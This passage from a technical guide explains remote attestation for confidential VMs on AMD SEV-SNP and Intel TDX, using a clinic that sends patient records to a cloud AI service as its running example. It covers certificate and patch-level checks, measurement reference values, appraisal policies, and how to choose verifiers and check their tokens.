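3. Check that the right intermediate key signed the certificate. This is the AMD SEV Key (ASK) for a VCEK and the AMD SEV-VLEK Key (ASVK) for a VLEK.
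4. Check that the AMD Root Key (ARK) signed the intermediate certificate, and compare the root with a stored copy. Each processor generation has its own root, although the chips codenamed Siena share Genoa's.
5. Check AMD's revocation list for that generation.
6. Compare the patch levels in the VCEK or VLEK certificate with the report and with the clinic's minimum.

The VCEK (Versioned Chip Endorsement Key) depends on the firmware's patch level as well as on the chip's secret:

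VCEK = f(chip's secret, TCB version)

Changing any security version number changes the key. According to AMD, firmware can compute the VCEK for its current level and lower levels. Someone who takes over old firmware therefore cannot use it to make the key for a newer level unless the chip's secret has leaked. Attackers have stolen signing keys, which is a separate problem.

AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) describes the service that issues the certificates. The service creates each one on request for a given chip and patch level, and it is valid for seven years. The service may reject identical requests made within ten seconds of each other, so AMD verifiers need a cache as well.

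Every VCEK certificate has serial number zero. Revocation lists identify certificates by issuer and serial number, so AMD's list cannot identify the VCEK of a single compromised chip. A clinic that learned of such a chip would itself have to block the chip's hardware ID.

### What a VLEK changes

AMD derives a VLEK (Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key) from a seed that it keeps for the cloud provider, with a different seed for each processor generation. When the provider requests a key for one of its machines, AMD encrypts the key material so that only that machine's chip can use it, and the provider then loads it. The hypervisor can bar a CVM from using the VCEK, so the AI service may not be able to choose between the two keys.

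The main benefit of a VLEK certificate is privacy for the provider. A VCEK certificate contains the chip's hardware ID, so customers who compare certificates can tell when they are on the same chip. A VLEK certificate contains the provider's identifier instead, according to AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023). The attestation report still contains a chip ID unless the host masks it.

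A VLEK also benefits the clinic because it shows that AMD prepared the key for the named provider. An attacker with their own chip would therefore also need access to the provider's account with AMD. A VCEK, like an Intel certificate, does not show who has the chip.

A leaked VLEK does more damage than a leaked VCEK. All of a provider's machines of the same generation and patch level share the VLEK, so an attacker who extracts it from one machine can sign reports that appear to come from any of them. With a VCEK, the attacker could impersonate only the one chip. A clinic that wants to accept only certain machines also needs VCEKs, because a VLEK certificate does not identify a machine.

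### Four patch levels in one AMD report

The four sets of version numbers in an AMD report can differ during an update even when all of them are correct. For example, while the clinic's CVM is running, the operator might install a fix that raises the version number of the SNP firmware, which manages CVMs, from 8 to 9.

| Moment | Current | Committed | Reported | Launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
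| Operator installs the fix provisionally | 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Operator commits the fix | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Operator lowers the reported level for a while | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Operator restores the level and starts a new CVM | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

A clinic that needs the fix should require 9 in all four columns. The reported level determines the signing key, so the clinic should compare that level with the certificate. If it checked only the current level, it would accept the server in the second row, where the operator has not committed the fix and can still return to the flawed firmware. A launch level of 8 means that the CVM started on that firmware. The update does not repair any damage from an exploit at that point, so the clinic should ask for a new CVM.

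In the fourth row, the clinic would refuse a server that has the fix until the operator raises the reported level again. Customers may be able to avoid this wait for new certificates by fetching certificates for future patch levels in advance. AMD's certificate specification describes this, but it also lists an error for requests above the latest level, so this is worth testing first.

### Why the certificate has to confirm the level

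An attacker who takes over an old version of AMD's firmware through a known vulnerability can write any number into the report's REPORTED_TCB field and sign the report with the VCEK for the old patch level. AMD's certificate for that key is genuine and may be valid for years. If the verifier compares only the number in the report with its minimum, it will accept the forged report.

However, the attacker cannot change the certificate. AMD writes each component's patch level into the certificate's extensions, which would still show the old level. The verifier should therefore check that the levels in the extensions meet its minimum and match REPORTED_TCB. Auditors of WhatsApp's AI service found a mistake in its patch-level check.

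A verifier can also fetch the certificate directly from AMD, as code published on docs.rs does, using the chip ID and patch level in the report. If the reported level is false, AMD returns the certificate for a key that the attacker does not have, and the signature check fails. This protection is lost if the verifier accepts a certificate from the server instead. The docs.rs code sends four version numbers, but the newer Turin chips need five. AMD treats a missing number as zero, so a valid report from a Turin server could fail the check.

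The certificate has no fields that correspond to the current, committed and launch levels. Only the firmware reports them, so they are useful only after the certificate has shown that the firmware is recent enough to trust.

On Intel servers, the SGX and PCE numbers come from the PCK certificate, but the TDX numbers come from the quote. The processor adds the TDX numbers to the local report, so they are only as reliable as the processor's microcode. This is a good reason to check the microcode's level in the certificate first.

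Google researchers reported one such flaw to AMD that could let an attacker load malicious microcode and remove a CVM's protection. The fix required new microcode on all affected platforms. Some also needed new SEV firmware so that the attestation report could show the fix was in place.

### Where AMD's minimums come from

AMD's certificate service supplies certificates and revocation lists, but no counterpart to Intel's list of levels and statuses. Whoever writes the verifier's policy has to take the minimums from AMD's security bulletins. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* gives these values for a flaw with the identifier CVE-2025-54510:

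| Processor series | Minimum for the SNP firmware, in hexadecimal | In decimal |
|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 | 1D, plus mitigation bit 4 | 29 |
| EPYC 8004 and 9004 | 1C | 28 |
| EPYC 9005 | 5 | 5 |

*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) lists the same flaw under the name Fabricked, with a severity of 5.9 out of 10. The fixes came out between 26 November and 15 December 2025, so a policy written before then would not require them.

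The bulletin gives these minimums in hexadecimal, but AMD's certificate service expects decimal, so 1C has to become 28. The verifier also has to compare each component with its own minimum. The microcode number is in the highest byte of the TCB version, so if the software compares all eight bytes as one large number, a server with microcode newer than the minimum will pass even if its SNP firmware is outdated.

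Some fixes do not show up in the version numbers, so a verifier that checks only those numbers would miss them. For EPYC 9004 and 9005 processors, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* refers to bit 5 of the report's platform information instead. According to AMD's firmware specification, this bit indicates that the firmware has checked for aliased memory addresses (two addresses that lead to the same memory) since the last reset and found none.

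Documentation for the Linux kernel (2026) describes a newer interface that lets an operator read which fixes the SNP firmware supports and which it has verified, with one bit for each fix. The meaning of a bit depends on the processor and the flaw. AMD publishes these meanings in its bulletins, so somebody has to read each new bulletin and update the policy by hand.

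## Deciding which measurements to accept

After the certificate and patch-level checks, the clinic knows that a genuine Intel processor with known firmware measured some software, but not which software. MRTD and the four RTMRs are 48-byte hashes, and the clinic cannot tell by looking at them whether they came from the AI service or from a program that leaks patient records. The clinic therefore needs a list of reference values from a source other than the server, and rules for handling values that are not on the list.

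### Computing the expected values

It is safer for the clinic to compute the accepted values from the files that the server should be running than to copy them from a server that seems to work. Copied values would let the clinic detect later changes, but if an intruder already controlled that server, the clinic would have approved the intruder's version.

Intel (2025) specifies how to calculate MRTD. As the hypervisor builds the CVM, the TDX module adds the address of each memory page to a running hash, along with the page's contents in 256-byte pieces. Anyone with the same firmware file can repeat these steps and should get the same result.

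The addresses are included because AMD's SEV, the predecessor of SEV-SNP, produced the same launch measurement regardless of how the hypervisor rearranged the blocks of initial memory. *undeSErVed trust* (2021) showed that a malicious hypervisor could reorder legitimate blocks so that they did something entirely different, without changing the measurement.

VirTEE has free tools that calculate the expected measurements, *sev-snp-measure* for AMD and *tdx-measure* for TDX. The AMD tool uses the firmware, the kernel, the initial files, the kernel's start-up options, and the number and type of virtual processors. The developers of *tdx-measure* validated it with Ubuntu 25.04 as both guest and host.

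The virtual hardware also affects the measurements. According to Dstack's *Computing measurements*, a release of Dstack, which is software for running applications in CVMs, has no universal set of values, because they depend on the number of GPUs, the memory layout for devices and the version of QEMU, the program that runs the virtual machine. The same AI service can therefore have one set of values with four GPUs and another with eight. Moving an identical disk image to another cloud can also change the values, because MRTD covers the virtual firmware, which often belongs to the cloud provider. If the provider does not publish its firmware, the clinic cannot compute MRTD and has to trust the value the provider gives.

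### Replaying the event log

Suppose one RTMR records the kernel, its start-up options and the AI application, with digests K, O and A. The register starts as 48 zero bytes, and under the rule given earlier for RTMR3 it goes through three values:

1. R1 = SHA-384(zeros ‖ K)
2. R2 = SHA-384(R1 ‖ O)
3. R3 = SHA-384(R2 ‖ A)

The quote contains only R3, so the verifier repeats the three steps from the log (K, O, A).

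Real values are 96 hexadecimal digits long, so the table below uses three-digit digests and a much simpler function. Each new value is the last three digits of 17 × old value + digest. The digests are 412 for the kernel, 268 for the options and 935 for the application.

| Log | After event 1 | After event 2 | After event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel, options, application | 412 | 272 | 559 |
| Same order, but the options' digest is 269 | 412 | 273 | 576 |
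| Kernel, application, options | 412 | 939 | 231 |

The log needs no signature and can pass through the cloud provider's systems, because the verifier replays it and compares the result with a signed value. If the provider deletes an event or edits a digest, the two values no longer match, and the verifier rejects the log.

The toy function is not secure, however, because an attacker who started the machine with the altered options could record 918 as the third digest and get 559 again. Nobody knows a practical way to find such a digest for SHA-384.

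A matching replay confirms the digests but not necessarily the descriptions next to them. An entry labelled "AI service, release 5" may carry the digest of some other program, so the verifier has to look up the digest and ignore the label. The log may also come in two parts, one for events before Linux starts and one kept by Linux. Brucker (2024), commenting on a proposed Linux interface for these registers, asked how the two would fit together. A verifier that receives only one part cannot replay a register that was extended by events in both.

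Some registers have no single correct final value. According to the documentation for *measured-boot-tools*, a set of programs for precomputing measurements, nobody can predict the order in which a running system starts its ordinary programs. For a register that records these programs, the verifier should replay the log to confirm that it is genuine, then judge each entry separately.

### Rebuilding the software from source

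So far, the clinic can connect a hash to a set of files. To connect the files to source code that somebody has read, it needs a reproducible build, which is a build that gives exactly the same bytes whenever anyone repeats it. Most builds do not, because timestamps, the order of files and the versions of tools end up in the output. The developer has to fix all of these and publish them. An outsider can then check a release:

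1. Download the source code for the release and the exact tools the developer lists.
2. Build the image.
3. Compute the measurements from the image and the server's configuration.
4. Compare them with the developer's reference values and with the quote.

The clinic doesn't have to do this itself if an independent party does it and publishes the results. The security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's AI service and found that outsiders could not reproduce the CVM images, which hindered third-party review (Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2026)).

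Even after a successful rebuild, somebody still has to read the source code to check that it is harmless. Rebuilding also won't expose a compromised compiler if every builder uses the same one, because they will all get the same compromised image.

For proprietary code, an alternative is to run the build inside a TEE. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) mentions one such build system, Kettle, in which a hardware-signed report links the source code and its dependencies to the finished image. The clinic would then have evidence of which source code went into the image without seeing the code. It would still need to trust whoever reviewed that code.

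### Signed manifests

A TDX server runs software from several companies, and each company knows the reference values only for its own software. The IETF is working on a common format for publishing these values, the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM). Draft 12, dated 1 November 2026, is in the working group's last call, the final round of comments before it leaves the group. The IETF intends to publish it as a Proposed Standard.

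*Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) defines a compact binary file that can contain reference values, minimum security version numbers and a validity period. When a company signs a manifest, other authorities may add their signatures, so an auditor could, for example, countersign the values for an AI service.

The draft also describes how a verifier should use these files. The verifier keeps a record of every claim about the server and of who has vouched for it. At first, only the server vouches for "RTMR1 is X". If a manifest from the kernel's developer contains X, the verifier adds the developer's name to that claim. If no manifest contains X, the verifier adds nothing, so the clinic's policy has to refuse the server unless the developer's name is on the claim.

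Each type of hardware also needs a profile that describes how its evidence fits the format. *Intel Profile for Remote Attestation* (Beaney, Chinchilla and colleagues, 2026) is an Internet-Draft from May 2026 that expires on 29 November 2026. *CoRIM profile for AMD SEV-SNP ATTESTATION_REPORT* (Glaze, 2025) is an individual proposal from a Google engineer, and its July 2025 version was set to expire in January 2026. NVIDIA supplies manifests for its GPUs separately. A clinic that buys a service today should therefore expect to receive reference values in the vendor's own format.

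As with Intel's collateral, someone could supply an old manifest that still lists a vulnerable kernel, so the clinic should check the validity period and set its own minimum version.

### Public transparency logs

A developer could sign one manifest for the public and give only the clinic another, for a version that leaks data. A transparency log makes this hard to hide. It is a public list whose operator can add entries but can't remove them unnoticed. The operator arranges the entries in a tree of hashes and signs the hash at the top. To prove that a release is in the log, the operator supplies the hashes along one path through the tree, about 20 for a log with a million entries. The clinic accepts a release only if it comes with such a proof.

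Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) requires that any attempt to weaken the confidentiality guarantee of WhatsApp's AI service either make the system stop or become publicly discoverable.

A log lets people discover a bad release, but only if someone looks for it. If the log contains only hashes and the code is secret, the public can learn that a new version exists but not what it does. The operator could also show the clinic a different log from the one everyone else sees, so independent witnesses should compare and countersign the log's top hash.

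### Keeping the list short

If one hash covers the firmware, kernel and application image, the clinic has to list an acceptable value for every combination the service may run on. With 3 firmware versions, 4 kernels and 5 application images, that is 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 values, and each new application image adds another 12. There are several ways to shorten the list.

| Method | What the clinic lists | After a new application image |
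|---|---|---|
| One hash for everything | 60 hashes | Add 12 |
| Separate registers | 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 hashes | Add 1 |
| Signer for the application | 7 hashes, 1 key and a minimum version | Nothing |
| Measured configuration that names the 5 images | 7 hashes and 1 configuration hash | Replace the configuration hash |
| Small loader that checks everything after it | 1 hash for the loader, which contains a key | Nothing |

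Separate registers are the simplest improvement, and TDX already has them. But they allow all 60 combinations, including untested ones such as an old firmware with a new kernel. On AMD, the launch measurement may cover both firmware and kernel, which gives 12 values for that measurement and 5 for the application in a virtual TPM.

If the clinic accepts a signer, new releases pass without any work by the clinic, but whoever holds the signing key can approve anything. According to Intel, newer versions of the TDX module directly support checking by signer. Software in the CVM presents a structure that the developer has signed, and the CVM's report then includes the signer, a product number and a security version. The feature currently covers only one layer of software, and it is optional, so the clinic would have to check that its server supports it.

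With measured configuration, a general-purpose image reads a file that determines what it may run, and the evidence includes the file's hash. In the *C8s* design, Asad and colleagues put either a list of permitted images or a customer's signing key into this file. They consider the list the stronger guarantee, but every change to it requires a new measured configuration. A verifier also can't tell from the configuration hash which of the listed images is running, because the hash is the same for all of them. Thijsman and colleagues extend the idea to data flows. Their manifest names the participants, the programs, the channels between them and the permitted outputs, and nobody can change it while the CVM runs.

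TDX has a field for such a hash, MRCONFIGID, but the hypervisor fills it in. The value is useful only if the software in the CVM hashes the configuration it received, compares the result with the field and stops if they differ.

A small loader checks programs so the clinic doesn't have to. The hardware measures the loader, and the loader verifies each program's signature or hash before starting it. The loader has less code to review than full virtual firmware, but a bug in it undermines every later check.

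The clinic could also delegate compiling the list. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes property attestation, in which a trusted authority supplies all the reference values that correspond to a property. A medical regulator could, for instance, list the releases that do not store records. The regulator would then have to examine every release.

### Inputs outside the measurement

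The measured software also reads outside inputs, such as environment variables, tables describing the hardware and files on disks, many of which the cloud provider controls. For each input, either the CVM must measure it before use and the clinic must check the result, or the software must treat it as hostile. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) lists this as its first lesson. The auditors had found configuration files that the service loaded after the measurement was taken.

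The documentation for TD Shim, a small loader for TDX, has almost the same rule. Before the loader uses any input from the hypervisor, it must extend a register with that input, unless MRTD already covers it. The larger TDX firmware documented in QEMU's source tree also measures its inputs from the host.

The hypervisor supplies the ACPI tables, which describe a machine's devices and power settings and can contain code that Linux runs. *BadAML*, a paper from 2025, describes how a malicious provider can use these tables to run code of its choice inside a CVM and still pass attestation. The developers of Contrast, a product for confidential containers, found that the attack worked on their AMD platforms. Their TDX platform was not affected because its firmware measures the tables into RTMR0 (Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-29914 · Go · Github.Com/Edgelesssys/Contrast* (2026)).

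That protection works only if someone compares RTMR0 with a reference value. RTMR0 also changes with the number of GPUs, so a clinic might be tempted to ignore it. A clinic that did so would accept malicious tables along with the harmless variations.

For AMD, Contrast instead treated the tables as hostile. Its modified Linux kernel still runs the tables' code but denies it access to the CVM's private memory. Privasys' *[PATCH] ACPI* (2026) proposes a similar guard for Linux in general, covering both TDX and SEV-SNP.

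Other inputs need their own treatment:

- **Environment variables.** A variable can make Linux load an extra library into a program, so the service should accept only named variables with permitted values, or take them from a measured file.
- **Read-only disks.** The developer can compute a tree of hashes over the disk and put the top hash into the kernel's start-up options. Linux then checks each block as it reads it, and the measurement of the options indirectly covers the whole disk. This also works for the AI model's weights.
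- **Writable disks.** Their contents change, so no fixed hash will do. The CVM should encrypt and authenticate the data, and should also be able to detect an old copy of the disk.
- **Unmeasured memory.** Intel lets the hypervisor add a page to a TDX CVM without measuring its contents, on the assumption that the CVM's software will wipe the page. The firmware has to do so before reading anything from it.

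### A policy for the clinic

An appraisal policy puts these decisions into rules that software can apply. There is no standard language for it, since the charter in IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* leaves policy formats out of the group's work. The clinic's rules for the TDX part of the evidence could look like this:

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Quote | Known format version, TDX type, valid signature and certificates |
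| Debug | Lowest eight bits of TDATTRIBUTES all zero |
| Other settings | SEPT_VE_DISABLE on; no attribute or processor feature that the developer has not listed |
| Patch level | UpToDate under the clinic's chosen evaluation number; each exception names an advisory and an end date |
| TDX module | Intel's own, at or above the minimum version |
| Firmware | MRTD is one of the 3 approved values |
| Virtual hardware | RTMR0 matches an approved server configuration |
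| Kernel, options and initial files | RTMR1 and RTMR2 are on the list |
| Application | The log replays to RTMR3, every event in it is on the list, and the release is not below the minimum |
| Configuration | MRCONFIGID matches the approved file |
| Anything else | Refuse |

The clinic needs further rules for the GPUs, the nonce and the connection key.

Debug mode needs its own rule because the hashes do not cover it. The hypervisor sets the CVM's attributes at launch, and MRTD covers only the initial memory, so a provider could start the approved image in debug mode and every measurement would still match. The same is true of the debug bit in AMD's policy field. Developers need debug mode for testing, so they should keep the test policy in a separate file that the production system cannot load.

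The last rule covers everything the clinic did not foresee, such as a missing field, a new quote version or an incomplete log. Checking software often gets this wrong by comparing only the fields the policy mentions, or by treating an empty list as permission for everything. The clinic can test for both errors by sending the verifier quotes that each contain one unapproved value.

Refusing unknown measurements by default will sometimes block a sound server. If the provider installs new firmware overnight, MRTD changes and the clinic's records stop reaching the server in the morning. The contract should require the provider to announce new values in advance, so that the clinic can accept both old and new values during the change. Afterwards, the clinic must delete the old values, or an attacker could reinstall the old firmware with its known flaws.

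### Who may change the list

Anyone who can add a hash to the list can get any program accepted, so permission to edit it is nearly as sensitive as access to the records. A reasonable arrangement is for the developer to propose new hashes and two people at the clinic to approve them. The approvers should sign the list with a key that is not stored on the verifier, because otherwise an intruder there could rewrite the list and sign it.

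Suppose the developer's release manager, or someone who has stolen the developer's signing key, publishes release 6 with a function that sends a copy of each record elsewhere. The signature is valid and the version number is higher. The processor is genuine, its firmware is current and debug mode is off. If the clinic accepts any release from this signer, release 6 will pass every check and receive records on its first day.

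If the clinic lists exact hashes, release 6 has to wait until somebody approves it. The wait helps only if the approver learns something about the release. The clinic could require a second signature from an auditor who has read the changes and rebuilt the image, along with proof that the release is in a public log. It could also wait a week or two after publication to give others time to examine the release.

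Waiting is risky when release 6 fixes a flaw that attackers are already using. For urgent fixes, the auditor could first review only the changed lines, and the clinic could approve the hash for a few days while the auditor does the full review. If the auditor can't finish even the short review in time, the clinic can stop sending records until that review is done.

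## Choosing who verifies, and reading the verdict

The clinic now has a policy for the verifier to apply, but whoever controls the verifier can approve any server, so the clinic has to decide who should run it. The clinic's own software also has to read the verdict correctly, because a signed token can contain a failed result.

### Passports and background checks

RFC 9334 describes two arrangements. In the background-check model, which the clinic used in the earlier exchange, the client receives the evidence and forwards it to a verifier. The model is named after employers who ask other institutions about an applicant. In the passport model, the AI service sends its evidence to the verifier, keeps the result and shows it to each client.

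| | Passport | Background check |
|---|---|---|
| Who contacts the verifier | The AI service | The clinic |
| Who picks the verifier | The AI service, from those the clinic accepts | The clinic |
| Delay | None for the client if the service already has a result | One call to the verifier for each check |
| If the verifier is down | Existing results work until they expire | New checks fail at once |
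| What the verifier's operator learns | Which servers ask for results | Which clients check which servers, and when |
| What the clinic learns | Only what is in the result | The evidence as well |
| What the parties must agree on | The format of the result | The format of the result, and a way to carry the evidence |

The passport's speed depends on reusing results. If the clinic insists on its own nonce, the AI service has to make new evidence and wait for the verifier to return a new result.

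The evidence can be sensitive for the AI service. Birkholz and colleagues point out that someone who learns that a device runs weak firmware can aim attacks better. A service with thousands of clients may prefer to show its evidence to only one verifier, and it can first require that verifier to prove its identity or even attest itself.

The two models can also be combined. One client runs a background check and returns the result to the AI service, which then shows it to other clients as a passport. Those other clients still have to trust the first client's verifier.

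For patient records, the background check is the better default. The clinic chooses the verifier and the policy, and one extra call at the start of a session adds little overhead if the session carries many records.

### The services on offer

| Verifier | Run by | Evidence | Policy | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Trust Authority | Intel | SGX, TDX, TPMs, NVIDIA GPUs | The customer's, if there is one | Signed token |
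| Azure Attestation | Microsoft | SGX, TPMs, Windows enclaves, SEV-SNP | Microsoft's baseline and the customer's policy | Signed token |
| Google Cloud Attestation | Google | Virtual TPM quotes from AMD SEV machines | Google's checks; the customer then compares the token with its own policy | Token |
| AWS Key Management Service | AWS | Nitro attestation documents | Conditions the customer attaches to a key | Key material encrypted for the enclave |
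| NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) | NVIDIA | GPU reports | NVIDIA's reference values | Signed token with a status for each GPU |
| Trustee or Veraison | Whoever installs it | Depends on the installed plugins | The installer's | Signed token |

Two of these won't work for the clinic's TDX server. Google Cloud's verification service supports only AMD SEV machines, according to the company's *Confidential VM attestation*, and AWS's key service relies on Nitro evidence.

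Azure Attestation's support for TDX is less clear. *Attested, Transparent, Sovereign* (Russinovich, 2026) lists the service as generally available in Azure. But Microsoft's overview names SGX and SEV-SNP but not TDX, even though Microsoft engineers co-wrote the draft format for verdicts on TDX machines in Azure. The clinic should get Microsoft to confirm what the service checks on a TDX machine before relying on it.

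Intel Trust Authority is the best fit on paper because it accepts TDX and GPU evidence in one request. Intel now offers it free, with optional paid support, everywhere except mainland China. The service has separate addresses for the US and the EU. When the free subscriptions began in June 2025, they covered only Azure, Google Cloud and IBM Cloud customers, so older advice about eligibility is out of date.

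According to Intel (2026), its attestation service checks the TDX quote itself and passes the GPU evidence to NRAS to verify. If NRAS is slow or down, Intel issues no token, even for a good CVM. NVIDIA guarantees no level of service to callers without an NRAS key and may throttle them, so a production system needs a key. Intel can instead use a local GPU verifier, which removes the call to NRAS during attestation but still depends on NVIDIA for reference values and certificate status.

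A free service can also end. Intel shut down all versions of its older SGX attestation service on 2 April 2025 and told users to migrate. The clinic should keep its policy in a form it can move to another verifier, and test the move once before it has to switch.

Trustee and Veraison are open-source programs that the clinic can run on its own machines. Trustee, part of the Confidential Containers project, has 11 verification plugins. It has one for ordinary TDX machines and another for TDX machines in Azure, where the evidence comes through a virtual TPM, so whoever installs it for this server has to pick the right one.

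The hosted services also keep records. The sample entry in Microsoft's *Azure Attestation logging* contains the time, the caller's account and IP address, the operation and the outcome. Intel's customers can look up past tokens in its portal, and AWS can record calls to its key service in the customer's audit log. None of these records needs to contain patient data, but with a background check they show which service the clinic connects to and when. Microsoft stores customer data for its attestation service in the geography where the customer sets up the service. The clinic should ask Google and NVIDIA what they keep and for how long.

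### What the verdict looks like

Most verdicts are variants of the Entity Attestation Token (EAT), which the IETF standardised as RFC 9711. An EAT is a signed list of claims, each a name paired with a value. It can be encoded as text, in the JSON Web Token format also used for website logins, or in a compact binary format. The standard is deliberately broad and covers both evidence and results, so each token should identify a profile, which is a document that specifies which claims must appear and what they mean.

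The EAT Attestation Result (EAR) is a format only for verdicts. It identifies the verifier and has a separate entry for each component, such as the CVM and each GPU. Each entry has an overall status and may identify the policy the verifier applied. The verifier may also include the original evidence, which is worth asking for because it lets someone else repeat the appraisal later.

An entry can contain a trustworthiness vector. This comes from AR4SI (Attestation Results for Secure Interactions), an IETF document that sorts findings into eight categories:

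| Category | What the verifier judges |
|---|---|
| Instance identity | Whether it recognises this particular machine |
| Configuration | Whether the settings are safe |
| Executables | Whether approved programs were loaded |
| File system | Whether the files are approved |
| Hardware | Whether the hardware and firmware are genuine and sound |
| Runtime opaque | Whether outsiders are kept from reading memory |
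| Storage opaque | Whether outsiders are kept from reading stored data |
| Sourced data | Whether data from other systems comes from sound sources |

The verifier gives each category a number. Numbers from 2 to 31 are affirming, 32 to 95 are a warning, and 96 to 127 mean that the verifier found a reason for distrust. Zero means that the verifier makes no claim, 1 means that it could not interpret some of the evidence, and −1 means that the verifier itself had a fault. The other negative numbers cover the same three tiers, but for non-standard reasons. Because the tiers get worse as the positive numbers rise, a rule such as "accept anything of 2 or more" would accept even results in the distrust tier.

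Suppose a verdict gives the CVM 2 for hardware and 3 for executables, and gives a GPU 32 for hardware. The 32 means that the GPU is genuine but has known vulnerabilities. A component's status is never better than the worst tier in its vector, so the GPU's can be no better than a warning. The CVM passes, but its 3 means that only approved programs loaded during start-up, while a 2 for executables would also cover the time after start-up. If the program that reads the records starts later, the clinic should require that 2.

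Such a vector could let the clinic apply one rule to Intel and AMD servers alike. In practice, this depends on the verifier, because Trustee issues EAR tokens, while Intel's and Microsoft's services have many claims of their own. In Intel's sample of a combined token, NVIDIA's findings appear as ordinary fields under Intel's signature, so a clinic that reads it relies on Intel to have checked NVIDIA's signature.

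### Checking the token

A valid signature is not enough, so the clinic's software needs all of these checks:

| Check | What to compare | What gets through without it |
|---|---|---|
| Signing key | A key from an address the clinic has stored in advance | A token the attacker signed |
| Issuer | The exact name of the clinic's chosen verifier or account | A genuine token issued under someone else's policy |
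| Audience | The clinic's own identifier, if the verifier sets one | A token made for another client |
| Time and nonce | The expiry time, and the nonce the clinic sent | An old token |
| Profile | The format the software was written for | A token whose claims have other meanings |
| Policy | The identifier and version or hash of the clinic's policy, listed as met | A token that met a weaker policy, or none |
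| Components | A passing status for the CVM and for every expected GPU | A token in which one part failed or is missing |

A token may include an address for the signing key. The software must not use that address unless it matches the stored one, because an attacker can put the address of their own key in a forged token. Azure publishes several certificates for different uses, so the software should choose the one whose key ID matches the ID in the token's header. If none matches, Microsoft says to try them all, though a stricter client could refresh its list once and then reject the token if there is still no match.

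The issuer check matters because customers of Azure Attestation can create their own providers, each with its own policy. The issuer in Microsoft's *Examples of an attestation token* is the address of one such provider. An attacker with an Azure account could set up a provider that accepts any software in a genuine TEE. That provider's tokens would be authentic Azure tokens, so a clinic that trusted every issuer under Microsoft's domain would accept them.

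By default, Intel's service returns a token whether or not the evidence met the customer's policies (Intel, 2025). One claim in the token lists the policies that matched, and another lists those that did not. Intel includes the second claim only if some policy failed. If the software only checks that this claim is absent, it will also accept a token for which nobody requested a policy, so the clinic has to check that its own policy is in the first list.

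Since April 2024, callers have been able to set an option called PolicyMustMatch, which stops Intel from issuing a token unless every requested policy matches. This is a useful second defence in a background check. In the passport model, the AI service makes the request and could leave the option off or ask for a different policy, so the clinic still has to read the claims.

The component check can also stop covering the GPUs when the service moves to a larger server with several of them. Intel's token for several GPUs has one overall result and a separate set of claims for each device, but policies written for the older single-GPU format apply only to single-GPU requests. The clinic should also check the debug status of each component.

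Profiles also change, as when Intel altered its profile and the profile's address in November 2023. Software that rejects unknown profiles will stop working when this happens. That is better than misreading a claim, but the clinic should subscribe to the verifier's release notes.

### A single point of trust

All of these checks assume that the verifier is honest and correct. If an intruder steals the verifier's signing key, a court orders its operator to approve a certain server, or its software has an ordinary bug, the resulting token still passes every check in the table. The clinic could detect the problem only if it had the evidence and had somebody else appraise it.

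The problem is worse if the cloud provider verifies its own machines. The clinic wanted attestation so that it would not have to trust the provider, but relying on a verdict signed by the provider still requires that trust. For SGX evidence, Azure Attestation uses a baseline maintained by another Microsoft service to determine which patch levels are acceptable. Microsoft says this greatly reduces failures caused by invalid or revoked Intel certificates, but a customer who wants a stricter standard has to write the rule for it.

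Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, reached the same view of cloud-run verifiers in a project with Volvo Group. Volvo plans to process video from its trucks in TEEs run by a mobile network operator, while keeping control of the verifier and the encryption keys. IMY's *Trusted execution environments for connected vehicles* (2026) notes that in conventional clouds the infrastructure owner commonly issues the attestations too, so the verifier is not independent. It does not recommend either arrangement as the only answer, but says an outside verifier could strengthen independence further.

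The choice of verifier may have legal effects. IMY found that Volvo's control of the verifier and the operator's very limited ability to carry out a processor's duties both weighed against classing the operator as a processor of personal data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The service was not yet running, and the assessment covers only that project, so a clinic's own cloud provider might still be classed as a processor.

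Intel's service is independent of the cloud, but Intel also makes the processor and certifies its keys. For a TDX server, choosing Intel as verifier adds no new company to those the clinic has to trust, because Intel could already certify a false key. The clinic does also have to trust the people and software that run the service.

The verifier is also less independent when the cloud provider supplies the values it checks against. Intel can automatically fill in the expected MRTD values for Google's TDX machines, and it updates them without any action by the customer. Those values come from Google, which also supplies the machines. A clinic that requires two people to approve each new hash could not use this feature.

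### Running the verifier locally

The most direct remedy is for the clinic to run Trustee or Veraison itself. No outside company can then issue a false verdict or log when the clinic connects. The clinic still depends on Intel's collateral and NVIDIA's reference values, but both are signed and can be cached.

Running the verifier mainly takes staff time. Somebody has to refresh the collateral, update the plugins, protect the signing key and respond when a new firmware version stops the service. The clinic should also leave out plugins it does not need, since each one parses files from untrusted machines. If the clinic hosts the verifier with the same cloud provider, the verifier has to run in an attested CVM, or the provider will control it.

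The clinic could even build the verification code into the software that sends the records. RFC 9334 allows the verifier and the relying party to share a machine, which leaves no token to forge or misread. But code that parses hostile files would then run on the same machine as patient data. Putting the verifier on a separate machine is safer, even though the clinic's software then has to check tokens.

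### Asking several verifiers

The rule for combining two verifiers' verdicts makes a large difference. The table assumes that each verifier is unreachable 0.1% of the time and that outages are independent.

| Rule | Wrong approvals needed to admit a bad server | Time per year without a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 1 | 8.8 hours |
| Either of two | 1 | 32 seconds |
| Both of two | 2 | 17.5 hours |
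| Two of three | 2 | 95 seconds |

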